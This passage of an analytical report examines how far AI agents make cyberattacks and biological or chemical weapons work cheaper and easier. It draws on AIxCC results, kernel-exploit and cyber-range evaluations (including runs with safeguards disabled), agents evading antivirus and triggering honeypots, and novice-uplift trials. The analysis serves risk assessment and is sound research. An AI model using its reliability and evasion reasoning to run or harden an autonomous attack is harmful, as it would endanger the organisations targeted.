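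Fuzzing Brain, also an academic team, fits least well with the view that the engineering keeps people out. AI wrote over 90% of its code. Its system, FuzzingBrain, is largely 23 separate strategies, each in its own short program with few connections to the rest. By its makers' account, it found 28 flaws, the same number as Trail of Bits, and it earned slightly more points for proofs. It also cost nearly twice as much to run, at about $2,700 per flaw. But the extra $35,800 is less than many engineers earn in six months, so a team would save money overall if letting AI write the code spared it six months of one such engineer's work.

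This doesn't show that a beginner could have done it. The researchers who directed the AI were good enough to beat most of the 42 teams, and they had to decide which strategies were worth trying and recognise when one worked. In this 2025 case, AI took over much of the programming, but people still supplied the knowledge of the field.

The result of 42-b3yond-6ug also raises doubts about how much the AI contributed. The system earned the second-most points for proofs but spent just $1,100 on models, which it used mainly for supporting jobs such as suggesting starting inputs. Zhang and colleagues compared the systems with ordinary fuzzing on many machines in parallel and found that the systems proved 22 flaws that fuzzing alone could not. They credit this substantial gain mostly to the models. But an attacker could have found roughly 30 of the 54 flaws with methods that predate language models,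 so the uplift from AI was much smaller than the total suggests.

Fifteen of those 22 flaws were in challenges that pointed the system to a recent change. Models were especially good at reading a short piece of new code and working out what input would break it. Attackers have the same advantage if they follow public changes to open-source projects, but not if they start from a large program with no hint.

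### What decided the scores

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores between the teams to stability. Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits largely because its system kept going through all seven phases of the round. Trail of Bits made little further progress after the third phase, and Theori made little after the fourth.

The likely trigger was a challenge based on Wireshark, whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. A system that didn't manage its disks carefully could fill them and crash. Zhang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, because the teams sent the organisers only selected records of their systems' activity. The cause of Lacrosse's failure is clearer. The machine that assigned work to all the others ran out of memory, and the system never recovered. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on Team Atlanta's patching agents, warns that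 one failure can stop a system that has to run continuously.

Other, less dramatic faults also hurt teams' results. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in the code that submitted results. Shellphish set its model budget incorrectly. Even the winning system failed silently on every challenge from one Java library. Some systems also missed flaws that plain fuzzing could find, for example because the program used an unusual build procedure, or because the flaw appeared only on the second run and the system had tested the input once. Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to the engineering of the surrounding software rather than to limits on what the AI could detect.

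Accuracy was the other large factor. Only 31.7% of Theori's patches and 23.3% of Fuzzing Brain's counted as accurate, mostly because each system sent bursts of bad submissions on a few challenges. Theori lost 16.3 points to the penalty and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, so it won $1.5 million less in prize money. Better systems and the coding agents that Zhang and colleagues ran for comparison also produced patches that stopped the crash but left its cause in place or changed what the program did.

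The semifinal exposed two flaws in the contest itself. A system could get credit for a patch only if it had also proved that the vulnerability existed, which hurt systems that were better at repair than discovery, and each target program needed a lot of separate setup. For the final, the organisers tested patches against every team's proofs and adopted OSS-Fuzz, an existing framework for fuzzing open-source software. They then held three unscored rehearsal rounds with different challenges under similar conditions, so that they and the teams could find and fix problems in their systems and procedures.

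The rehearsals evidently missed the disk, memory and submission faults, even though the teams had a year, $2 million each and the organisers' help. This supports the view that large pipelines are hard to make reliable. It is weaker evidence that brittleness would stop a criminal, because small faults did unusual damage in the contest. Under its rules, engineers could not clear a full disk or restart a crashed scheduler, which may take an attentive operator a few minutes. A criminal also would not care about the bad patches that kept Theori out of second place.

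### What publication did to the next user's costs

Anyone can now download the finalists' systems. Under the contest's rules, teams had to release their systems as open source to accept prize money or compete in the final, according to a message on a mailing list run by Openwall (2024), a security project. Four teams published their systems on the day of the awards, and the other three had until later that month.

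This removes nearly all of the design cost for the next user. If someone spent $10,000 installing and adapting the Trail of Bits system and then matched its contest results, each of the 28 flaws would cost about $1,770, including $360 for setup. A builder who had spent $2 million would pay about $72,800 per flaw.

The $10,000 figure is an assumption, and the sources disagree about how easy the systems are to reuse. Trail of Bits says its published version runs on a laptop. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious about the finalists as a group, because the teams designed their systems for large cloud clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge. They consider this a barrier for individual developers and small teams, and it would also hinder a lone attacker.

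That barrier is falling because others have taken on part of the work. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) announced that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) was adopting OSS-CRS, a project to make the contest's technology usable in practice. The announcement came about eight months after the first systems were released, so publication alone had evidently not been enough for practical use. OpenSSF now also hosts FuzzingBrain.

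After the contest, FuzzingBrain's makers ran it on other open-source software. FuzzingBrain's website reports 62 further flaws in 26 projects, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. The initial investment in development therefore kept producing results long after the six-day final. However, these are the team's own figures, and its members knew the system well, so the results don't show what a stranger could do with the same code.

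Publication also helps defenders. If maintainers run the same systems first and fix what they find, an attacker who downloads a copy later will find fewer usable flaws, and each will cost more to find. Zhang and colleagues defend publication on these grounds, while acknowledging that their analysis could help someone build malicious tools. Their argument is strongest for well-maintained projects and weaker for software whose maintainers lack the time to run the systems or whose users are slow to install fixes.

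### From a crash to a working attack

The contest gave no points for exploits, so none of these figures includes the cost of making one. A system's attack-like work ended once it produced an input that made the target fail under test. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, held from 2014 to 2016, did cover exploitation, but of simplified programs.

Those tests make failures easier to see. Testers add checking code that stops the program at the first sign of an error. Ordinary users' copies usually lack this code, so an input that stops the program in testing may have no noticeable effect on them. The organisers also supplied about 300 small programs that feed test inputs directly into particular parts of the software. An attacker has to get the same input to the same part from outside, past any earlier checks, and sometimes there is no way to do this.

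Even when there is a route, a crash is usually less useful to an attacker than control of the machine. Most of the real flaws that the systems found in Java programs made the target run out of memory or a related resource. Two of the ten real flaws in C programs were buffer overflows, which attackers have often used to take control of computers. To do so, an attacker generally has to work out how to steer the failure and get past the protections that operating systems have added against such attacks. The attacker then has to find a victim who runs the vulnerable version. Someone who only wants to knock a service offline can skip much of this, since a repeatable crash may be enough.

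Carney's slides describe a vulnerability as a bug on which someone has spent more time than anyone would reasonably expect. The $1,400 that Trail of Bits spent per flaw therefore paid for a bug that someone might, with more work, develop into an exploit. If one in twenty of these bugs could become a useful exploit, an attacker would spend about $28,000 on bugs for each exploit, before paying for the work of turning the bug into an attack.

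## Why long pipelines break, and when they recover

A chain of steps is less reliable than any single step in it. If each of 32 steps works 95% of the time and a single failure ends the attack, the attack succeeds only 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). This is the simplest reason to expect long AI pipelines to break, but it assumes they can't recover. If a pipeline notices every failure and retries the failed step once, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. The attack then succeeds 92% of the time (0.9975³² ≈ 0.92).

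### When a retry helps

The 92% rests on three assumptions. Errors are independent, so a second try has the same 95% chance as the first. The pipeline detects every failure. And a failed try does no damage. A single extra term can represent all three. If q is the chance that a try works, and r is the share of failures after which a second try still has its normal chance, then a step succeeds with probability

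q + (1 − q)·r·q

With q at 0.95 and r at 1, the 32-step attack succeeds 92% of the time. If one failure in ten locks the attacker out, r drops to 0.9 and the attack succeeds 79% of the time. If half of all failures go unnoticed, or come from something the model can't do however often it tries, r drops to 0.5 and the attack succeeds 43% of the time.

Attackers can keep r high while they work on their own computers. Someone looking for a way to exploit a program can download it, try an attack unobserved, see whether it worked and restore a clean copy after a crash. On a live, defended system, a failed attempt may crash the server and prompt an administrator to investigate, and the attacker often can't see why it failed. If a model's first attempt relied on a wrong assumption about the network, its next attempt probably will too.

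### Failures that repeat

Many failures repeat even in a laboratory. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents KEX-bench, a test of attacks on the kernel, the core part of an operating system that controls the rest of the machine. It has 45 tasks, 25 on Linux and 20 on Windows, based on 40 publicly known flaws. In each task, the agent must use a flaw to gain a precise form of control, such as writing a chosen value to a chosen place in protected memory. A separate program then checks the machine to see whether the agent succeeded. Such control is one building block of an attack, so success falls well short of a complete break-in.

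The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, solved 14 of the 25 Linux tasks and 1 of the 20 Windows tasks when given only a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. When it started from an existing demonstration of the flaw, it solved 31 of the 45 tasks. In 7 of the 11 Linux tasks that it failed without a demonstration, the agent had already reached the flaw or made the kernel malfunction but couldn't turn that into control. GPT-5.4, running in Codex, caused crashes in 17 Linux tasks and gained control in only 5. The AI Cyber Challenge left out this step from crash to control.

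These rates probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do, because Jang and colleagues didn't test Claude Mythos Preview or anything newer. The results also don't establish that Windows is much harder to attack, because the Windows tasks all required the same form of control and agents had to work without the source code.

Jang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 five more times on the tasks with demonstrations, which lets us check how much retries help. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) provide a similar check in *AgentCyberRange*, where they gave six agents three tries each at finding 110 flaws in real web applications and at taking over machines in eight simulated company networks. The table uses their results for GPT-5.5 in Codex, the strongest of the six. Its third column shows the share of tasks that the agent would have solved at least once if every try at every task had the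 same independent chance of success.

| Test | Average for one try | Expected after all tries | Actual after all tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications, 3 tries | 16% | 41% | 28% |
| Company networks, 3 tries | 32% | 68% | 44% |
| Linux kernel, 5 tries | 41% | 93% | 84% |
| Windows kernel, 5 tries | 24% | 75% | 35% |

Retries helped in every test, but less than they would have if the attempts were independent. The gap was largest for Windows, where the five runs averaged nearly five successes each but solved only seven different tasks in total. The model solved some tasks fairly often and others never, so retries mostly repeated earlier results.

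### Noticing that a step has failed

Feedback on failures can greatly improve an agent's success rate. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had agents construct inputs that would steer real programs down a chosen path in their code. Some attempts used the source code alone, while others also used a tool that reported how close an input had come. Across seven models running in Claude Code, this feedback raised the average success rate from 19.3% to 36.4%. GLM-5.1 improved from 1.7% to 23.3%, while Qwen3.8-Max, the best performer, improved only from 50% to 55%. Each model had just one try per task, so the individual figures are rough, but weaker models seem to depend more on feedback.

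A live target rarely supplies such a score. An attacker who sends an input to a remote server may learn only that the server didn't reply, which could mean a crash, a blocked connection or a wrong address.

The agent also has to keep going once it knows that it has failed. In two-thirds of KEX-bench's failed Linux runs with a demonstration, the agent submitted at least one attempt for checking, but the run ended with more than a tenth of the allowed tool calls unused. But more persistence doesn't always help. When Jang and colleagues reran five difficult Windows failures with double the allowance and revised instructions, only one succeeded.

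False reports of success do more harm in a chain than failures that the agent admits, because every later step builds on them. If an agent wrongly records that it controls a machine, it may spend hours trying to reach others from there. Jang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used separate programs to check what an agent had achieved instead of accepting its own account. The builder of a criminal pipeline needs similar checks. Some are easy to write, for example to test whether a password opens an account, but it is harder to check automatically whether stolen files are worth a ransom.

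Defenders can also create false successes on purpose with honeypots, which are fake services that look vulnerable and alert the defenders when attacked. Liu and colleagues found that agents repeatedly triggered honeypots. An automatic check that tests only for a successful login would record a honeypot as progress.

### Finding a way through an unfamiliar network

In a network attack, the agent has to work out the steps as well as carry them out. The best-known test of this is AISI's 32-step exercise, The Last Ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the exercise's network as about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to find a way to take it over completely.

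In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the model had finished in 6 of 10. If all 32 steps were equally hard, these results would imply a success rate per step of 96.3% for the first version and 98.4% for the second, counting steps where the model recovered from an error as successes. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would then be enough to double the completion rate.

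The steps don't seem to be equally hard. The seven unfinished attempts in April got through about 18 steps on average, but they would have stopped after about 12 if every step were equally hard. A few difficult steps late in the attack probably caused most of the failures. A builder who found a way past those steps could improve the pipeline without making the other steps more reliable.

Each version had only ten attempts, so the true completion rates are very uncertain. The 95% interval is 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the second, so chance alone could explain the difference. AISI's other network, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence of progress. It simulates an industrial control system, and the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one never did. GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones also varied a little, from 2 completions in 10 attempts in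 Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* to 3 in 10 in AISI's May results.

Cheaper models can make many more attempts for the same money. According to AISI, a full-length run cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the price of one Opus run would buy about 71 DeepSeek runs. But the extra runs don't help if they all stall at the same step. AISI can't tell from the runs whether models stall because they lack the hacking skill for a step or because they lose track of a long plan. More attempts might help a model that loses track of the plan, but probably not one that lacks the skill.

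The Last Ones was an easy target in important ways. AISI had planted a route through the network. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and AISI didn't penalise models for actions that would have set off alerts. The assumption that failed attempts do no damage was therefore mostly true by design.

Liu and colleagues made their networks harder to navigate, partly by adding distractions, and 113 of the 156 machines were not on any planned attack route. Agents wasted many steps on machines with nothing to exploit. They also took over machines but missed information there that would have led them further. In the web applications, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that were two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six away. With more specific hints, its success rate rose from 16.1% to 33.0% on web applications and from 31.7% to 46.3% on company networks,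 so part of its difficulty was finding where to attack. An attacker who already knows the target, such as a former employee, could supply some of the same hints.

More recent models cope much better with unfamiliar networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) covers a harder simulated network with stronger security controls and no planted route. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11, excluding one run cut short by an unrelated infrastructure problem. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With only 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could be as low as 74%, but even that would be far above the April result on an easier network. AISI had not expected any public model to solve Zero Energy in 2026,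 according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

How the models succeeded also matters to the premise that pipelines break easily. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI gave them only an objective. Since no expert had laid out the steps, a wrong turn could delay the run without ending it. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and used $168 worth of tokens, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and used $429 worth.

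Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-defended company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was monitoring the network or responding to alerts. One of Windows' protections for stored passwords was off, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. The result is strong evidence that an agent can recover from its own errors over many hours, at least when nobody else reacts to them.

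### How pipelines decay

A pipeline that works today may fail next month because the provider has replaced the model or banned the user's account. A replacement can work better, as the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview did in AISI's tests, but instructions and checks tuned to one version may not suit the next. Running an open-weight model avoids this problem because, as AISI points out, the provider can't change or withdraw it. But the best open-weight models AISI tested trailed the frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months.

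Keeping the model fixed doesn't stop the target from changing. A software update can close the flaw a pipeline depends on, and a redesigned login page can break a script that expects the old one. Some changes happen during an attack. Liu and colleagues had some machines restart periodically, so an agent that hadn't prepared a way back in would lose its access.

A pipeline with a fixed procedure needs someone to repair it after such changes. An agent that can inspect what changed and rewrite its own tools, as the Astra models did in Zero Energy, may need much less repair. Upkeep would then become part of the running cost, because each attack would use more tokens to find what has changed and fewer hours of an engineer's time. This is an inference from a single simulated network, and it doesn't apply to a pipeline that depends on one particular flaw, because an update can suddenly make that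 pipeline useless.

### Many targets or one

An unreliable attack pipeline is a much bigger obstacle for an attacker who has to keep attacking the same target than for one who can skip difficult targets and try others. In Jang and colleagues' Windows results, five runs at each of 20 tasks produced 24 successes in 100 tries, but solved only seven different tasks. An attacker who instead made one try at each of 100 comparable targets could expect to break into about 24.

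A low success rate is therefore little comfort to the public as a whole, because an extortion gang doesn't much care which organisations it breaches, provided they can pay. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), considers it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

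A spy who wants one company's files and needs to stay hidden is in a very different position. Suppose the spy's pipeline completes all 32 steps 92% of the time, but each step has a 3% chance of setting off an alarm that someone acts on. Only 38% of attacks would set off no such alarm, and about 35% would both finish and stay hidden. Retries make detection more likely because each extra action could be noticed.

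Models also seem to be improving more slowly at staying hidden than at other attack skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate tasks. The average success rate rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra in finding and exploiting flaws, and from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Liu and colleagues observed a similar imbalance. Their agents could alter malicious files that antivirus software had removed and regain access, but doing so left warnings in the logs.

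Those warnings help only if someone reads them in time. Haigh says the Zero Energy results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But many organisations have no such team. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra takes 15 hours, so it could start on Friday evening and finish well before Monday morning. Diario TI reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

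The spy can do some of the work against a single target out of sight. If the company uses software that anyone can obtain, the spy can search a private copy for flaws and retry as often as money allows. Drew Breunig, cited by Willison (2026), concludes that defenders will have to spend more tokens on finding exploits than attackers do. That describes the private search reasonably well, though the repeated failures in KEX-bench suggest that spending more on the same problem can achieve very little. It describes the break-in less well, because the attacker may run out of chances before running out of money.

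Skilled attackers can also take over by hand at the steps where the pipeline is noisy or tends to fail. AISI thinks a person steering the agent could improve on its Zero Energy results, although it hasn't measured by how much. Brittleness therefore hinders a novice more than an expert when the target is well guarded, and it does little to stop either from attacking thousands of poorly guarded targets.

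## Whether a pipeline built for one field works in another

The pipelines described so far all attack or defend software. If someone could adapt one to biology or chemistry with a few days' work, a single good design could be used for many kinds of harm. The work this would take depends on which parts of the pipeline are specific to its field.

### What ties a pipeline to its field

Suppose the accountant with the invoice system wants it to check rental contracts instead. The code that calls the model, retries failed steps and saves the results needs almost no change. But the system needs different *tools and data*, such as a property register in place of the list of approved suppliers. It also needs a different *test of success*, because a contract has no line items that must add up to a total. The *steps outside the computer* change too, since a clerk who used to phone suppliers may now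 have to visit a flat to check that the heating works.

A coding assistant could probably connect the system to the register in an afternoon, but it can't visit the flat. It can write the new test of success only if the documents contain the answer.

Connecting tools to AI agents has become much easier. *AI for Biologists* (2026) compares the Model Context Protocol, a standard released in late 2024, to USB. Once someone has packaged a database or program to fit the standard, any compatible agent can use it. People can assemble biology agents quickly because most of the other parts are general-purpose. The packaging still matters, though one person can do it for everyone. In one comparison, tools made specially for a genetics model outperformed general agents.

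*PRAXIS* (2026) objects that connecting a model to tools doesn't make it a trained researcher. A trained biologist knows which results need checking, which methods don't suit a problem and which approaches to abandon, and instructions can't guarantee that a model will know these things. The paper proposes giving the agent a library of past cases, including failures, to consult as it works. Such a library is software too, so anyone who obtained a copy would gain some of its makers' experience, but the makers would first have to gain that experience and write it down.

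### How long it takes to find out whether something worked

Agents that attack software can often test an exploit within seconds, and agents in biology get some feedback as quickly. The survey *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) describes biology agents that run their code and revise it based on the results. But this only tests the code. An analysis that runs without errors can still be wrong about the cells or molecules it describes, and checking that takes an experiment.

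The delay matters most to someone who relies on many attempts. At the 1.7% success rate that Irregular measured in one of its hacking challenges, a success takes about 59 attempts on average. That is about half an hour if each attempt takes 30 seconds, but more than a year if each is a laboratory experiment that takes a week. Running experiments side by side would save time, but each one still uses materials and labour. A low success rate is therefore a much bigger obstacle in a laboratory than on a computer.

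Scientists can avoid some experiments by using models that predict the results. Suppose a drug company has 100,000 candidate molecules, of which 100 would work. A model that picks out 90% of the good ones and wrongly picks 5% of the rest would leave about 5,100 to test, and fewer than one in 50 of those would work. This saves a lot of laboratory time, but the company still has to run thousands of experiments.

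The predictions are also less reliable for unfamiliar cases. Large biological models still struggle with cases that differ significantly from their training data, and purpose-built tools outperform them on specific tasks, according to *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), from the US National Academies, likewise found that AI models had limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease. Better software alone may not fix this, because the data that would improve the predictions come largely from experiments.

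### The 2022 drug-discovery case

The best-known example of a scientific AI tool turned to a harmful purpose comes from a 2022 paper by Fabio Urbina and colleagues. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how specialists at a drug-discovery company redirected an existing tool towards toxicity as a demonstration for a conference on weapons threats. The tool produced only predictions, and the researchers did not make or test anything.

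The tool did one narrow job towards a goal that people chose. It couldn't plan a project, hold a conversation or act in the world, so the case is good evidence that a system can have a dangerous capability without anything like general agency. Scientific advisers to the OPCW, which oversees the international ban on chemical weapons, conclude in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that such models can, in some configurations, reduce the expertise needed to identify hazardous chemicals.

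The drug-discovery case is much weaker evidence that a novice could do the same. Experts did the work with their own company's software, and Urbina told Scientific American that it was no different from what they had done before. The case also doesn't show that pipelines transfer between fields. Drug developers already study toxicity because they need to avoid it, so the specialists changed the tool's purpose but stayed in the same field. An attacker who reused one of the AI Cyber Challenge systems would also stay in the same field. Making the drug-discovery tool look for software flaws would have meant starting more or less from scratch.

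The case also leaves out everything that comes after a prediction. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, objected that past weapons programmes repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that generating candidates so easily could still speed up weapons development. The speedup depends on how long the other steps take. If choosing a candidate takes a tenth of a project's time, a tool that does it instantly shortens the project by only a tenth.

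### Whether general agents can operate scientific software

The drug-discovery tool needed a specialist to run it. General-purpose agents might remove that need if they can choose and operate the right scientific software for someone without the training.

Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested this at RAND with agents based on seven leading models. When asked which tool could perform a named function, such as designing a protein, many of the models scored close to 80%. All seven did worse when the question described a situation in a research project and the model had to work out what kind of tool was needed. A trained biologist would normally make that judgement, so the lower scores suggest that training in biology still matters.

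The researchers then had agents attempt simple tasks with two specialist programs. The agents could operate both, though most couldn't do so every time. Many failures came from mishandled data and other errors in working unattended. These look like the general faults agents show in other computer work, and they will probably become less common as agents improve.

One of the two harnesses in these tests was Cursor's command-line agent, a tool made for programmers. It could operate biological software, which counts against the claim that pipelines don't transfer between fields. But Lee and colleagues tested only the early stages of using that software, on deliberately simple tasks, so the result doesn't refute the claim.

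Lee and colleagues also gave the agents varying amounts of biological detail, to imitate users with more or less knowledge. More detail didn't reliably help. If that holds more widely, an expert gains less advantage over a novice from knowing what to ask for. But on at least one task, the extra information didn't address the mistakes the agents were making, so an expert who watched the agent and corrected it might do much better.

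Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, which tested 15 models on protein-design software. Seven refused every task, and the other eight varied widely in performance. The paper concludes that current models can substantially lower the barriers to protein design but are inconsistent at planning and at combining biological knowledge with tool use. The two best performers, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, now have more capable successors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, concludes only that agents may reduce the expertise required (*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, 2026).

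The many refusals in both tests show that providers can block users' access to some capabilities, but a refusal doesn't mean that the model lacks the skill.

A harmless example with newer models gives some idea of how much specialist preparation an agent still needs. In *Morpheus.AI* (2026), agents built simulations of living tissue in specialist modelling software without human help. The researchers tried five sets of tools and found that the choice of model mattered more. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, scored 0.60 out of 1 without web search and 0.73 with web access and a plain command line. A library of reference material didn't raise its score further.

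This appears to conflict with the finding in *AI for Biologists* that packaging matters, but the two results concern different software, and packaging may matter more when a tool is harder to use. Either way, the preparation is digital and easy to copy. The Morpheus agents also had a large advantage over anyone working with real tissue, because a second model could immediately score each simulation against a list of criteria.

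### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

The best evidence on the physical side comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the other 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

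| Completed the core sequence | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The group with AI did no better than the group without it, and both did far worse than anyone had predicted. At least for the models of mid-2025, high scores on biology questions did not mean that a model could make a novice competent in the laboratory.

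The trial doesn't show that AI made no difference, though, because only nine people completed the sequence. The 95% interval includes both AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and AI multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Some of the other results favour AI. In a cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

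The participants' experience may explain why AI didn't help more. Models often gave wrong answers on the task that depended most on exact genetic sequences, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. People who used the models more heavily weren't more likely to succeed at growing cells.

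The trial was in some ways easier than working alone would be for a novice, because Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. But it may understate what AI can do now, because the participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and both the models and the tools built around them have improved since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

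*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that, on biology tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. The models often scored higher still when they worked alone, so working with novices probably lowered their scores.

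The two trials aren't directly comparable, because one measured accuracy on set problems and the other success in physical tasks. But the gap between their results is what one would expect if AI mostly supplies knowledge and planning. A novice can let the model do nearly everything when the work is done entirely on a computer, as in many cyberattacks, but still has to do laboratory work by hand.

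### The people in Anthropic's biological cases

Neither trial can show who is trying to use AI for dangerous biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides some of the first public evidence from an AI company. It describes five cases in which people used Anthropic's models for work that could support biological weapons development. The people involved were working scientists, including virologists, a researcher with a credible institutional background and an applicant for funding at a state-associated laboratory for infectious diseases. The other two cases involved researchers in state-supported programmes. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm.

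None of the five cases involves a novice who used AI in place of scientific training. This fits the view that training and institutions still matter, but five cases that a company chose to publish can't show how common novices are. A novice who asked a few questions and gave up would be less likely to attract an investigation than a scientist who used the models for weeks.

### What software can and can't replace

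According to the OPCW's advisers, a lack of hands-on knowledge and limited access to starting materials, specialised equipment and supply chains have historically kept people from making chemical weapons. AI tools already help with planning, which lowers one technical barrier.

The need for hands-on knowledge could partly weaken as a barrier. An agent can learn from written records of what went wrong and why, but it can't give a beginner steady hands or a practised eye. Automation might make those skills less necessary. A *cloud laboratory* uses robots to run experiments that customers order online, and a *self-driving laboratory* also chooses the next experiment itself. OPCW cites a count of 15 organisations that run cloud laboratories. Its advisers expect such systems to reduce reliance on human expertise, although most automated laboratories are still in advanced research settings and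 their future is hard to predict.

A customer of a cloud laboratory relies on the provider to overcome the physical barrier. The provider owns the equipment, handles the materials and can check who its customers are. Access to the service therefore becomes more important than before and the customer's own skill less so, as with someone who relies on a commercial AI model. The advisers point out that authorities who monitor purchases of chemicals and equipment would see only part of such work, so checks on customers and records of their orders would become more important.

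The claim that pipelines don't transfer between fields is weakest for the parts that are purely software. General agents can already connect to specialist tools, choose among them and run them with some success, and these abilities should keep improving. Prediction is harder to improve with software alone because it depends on experimental data. Software also can't replace materials, equipment or a physical test of the result.

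A criminal with an excellent pipeline for attacking software is thus only slightly closer to a biological or chemical weapon. A trained scientist with a laboratory has much more to gain from the same general-purpose agents, because the scientist already has most of what the agents can't provide.

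## What trials show about AI help for unskilled attackers

Hacking requires no laboratory or restricted materials, so AI is more likely to make a novice dangerous there than in biology. Several research groups have compared how people perform on hacking exercises with and without AI. Their results differ widely, partly because the studies left different parts of the work to the participants.

### Planning, building and checking

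Hacking takes three kinds of expertise. *Planning* is knowing what to build, including which weaknesses to look for and in what order. *Building* is writing and running the code. *Checking* is recognising when the output is wrong, for example when a supposed flaw isn't real or when an approach that has failed ten times will fail again. AI that helps with only one of these may not change the outcome, because even a novice with a sensible plan and working code can spend a day attacking a flaw that doesn't exist.

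Much of the evidence comes from *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which a successful attack reveals a secret piece of text called the flag. Players who find the flag know that their attack worked, but until then they have to notice for themselves when they are on the wrong track. Real targets have no flags, so these challenges probably understate how much checking a real attack requires.

### RAND's randomised trial

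The most direct test of whether AI helps unskilled attackers is a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half worked without AI, and the other half could use leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

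The participants included novices and more technical people, some of whom had a security background. According to a later RAND report, they used the models as chatbots and had eight hours for the challenges. A chatbot can plan an attack and write code for it, but the participants had to follow its advice themselves and work out why it failed when it did. The trial therefore tested all three kinds of expertise together, and the participants did much of the checking.

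The separate control group improved on earlier work at Meta. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes a study in which 62 employees, half of them security experts, spent an hour on hacking tasks with a search engine, then another hour with the search engine and the model Llama 3 405B. Whatever they learned in the first hour would have helped them in the second, so the design couldn't separate the model's help from practice.

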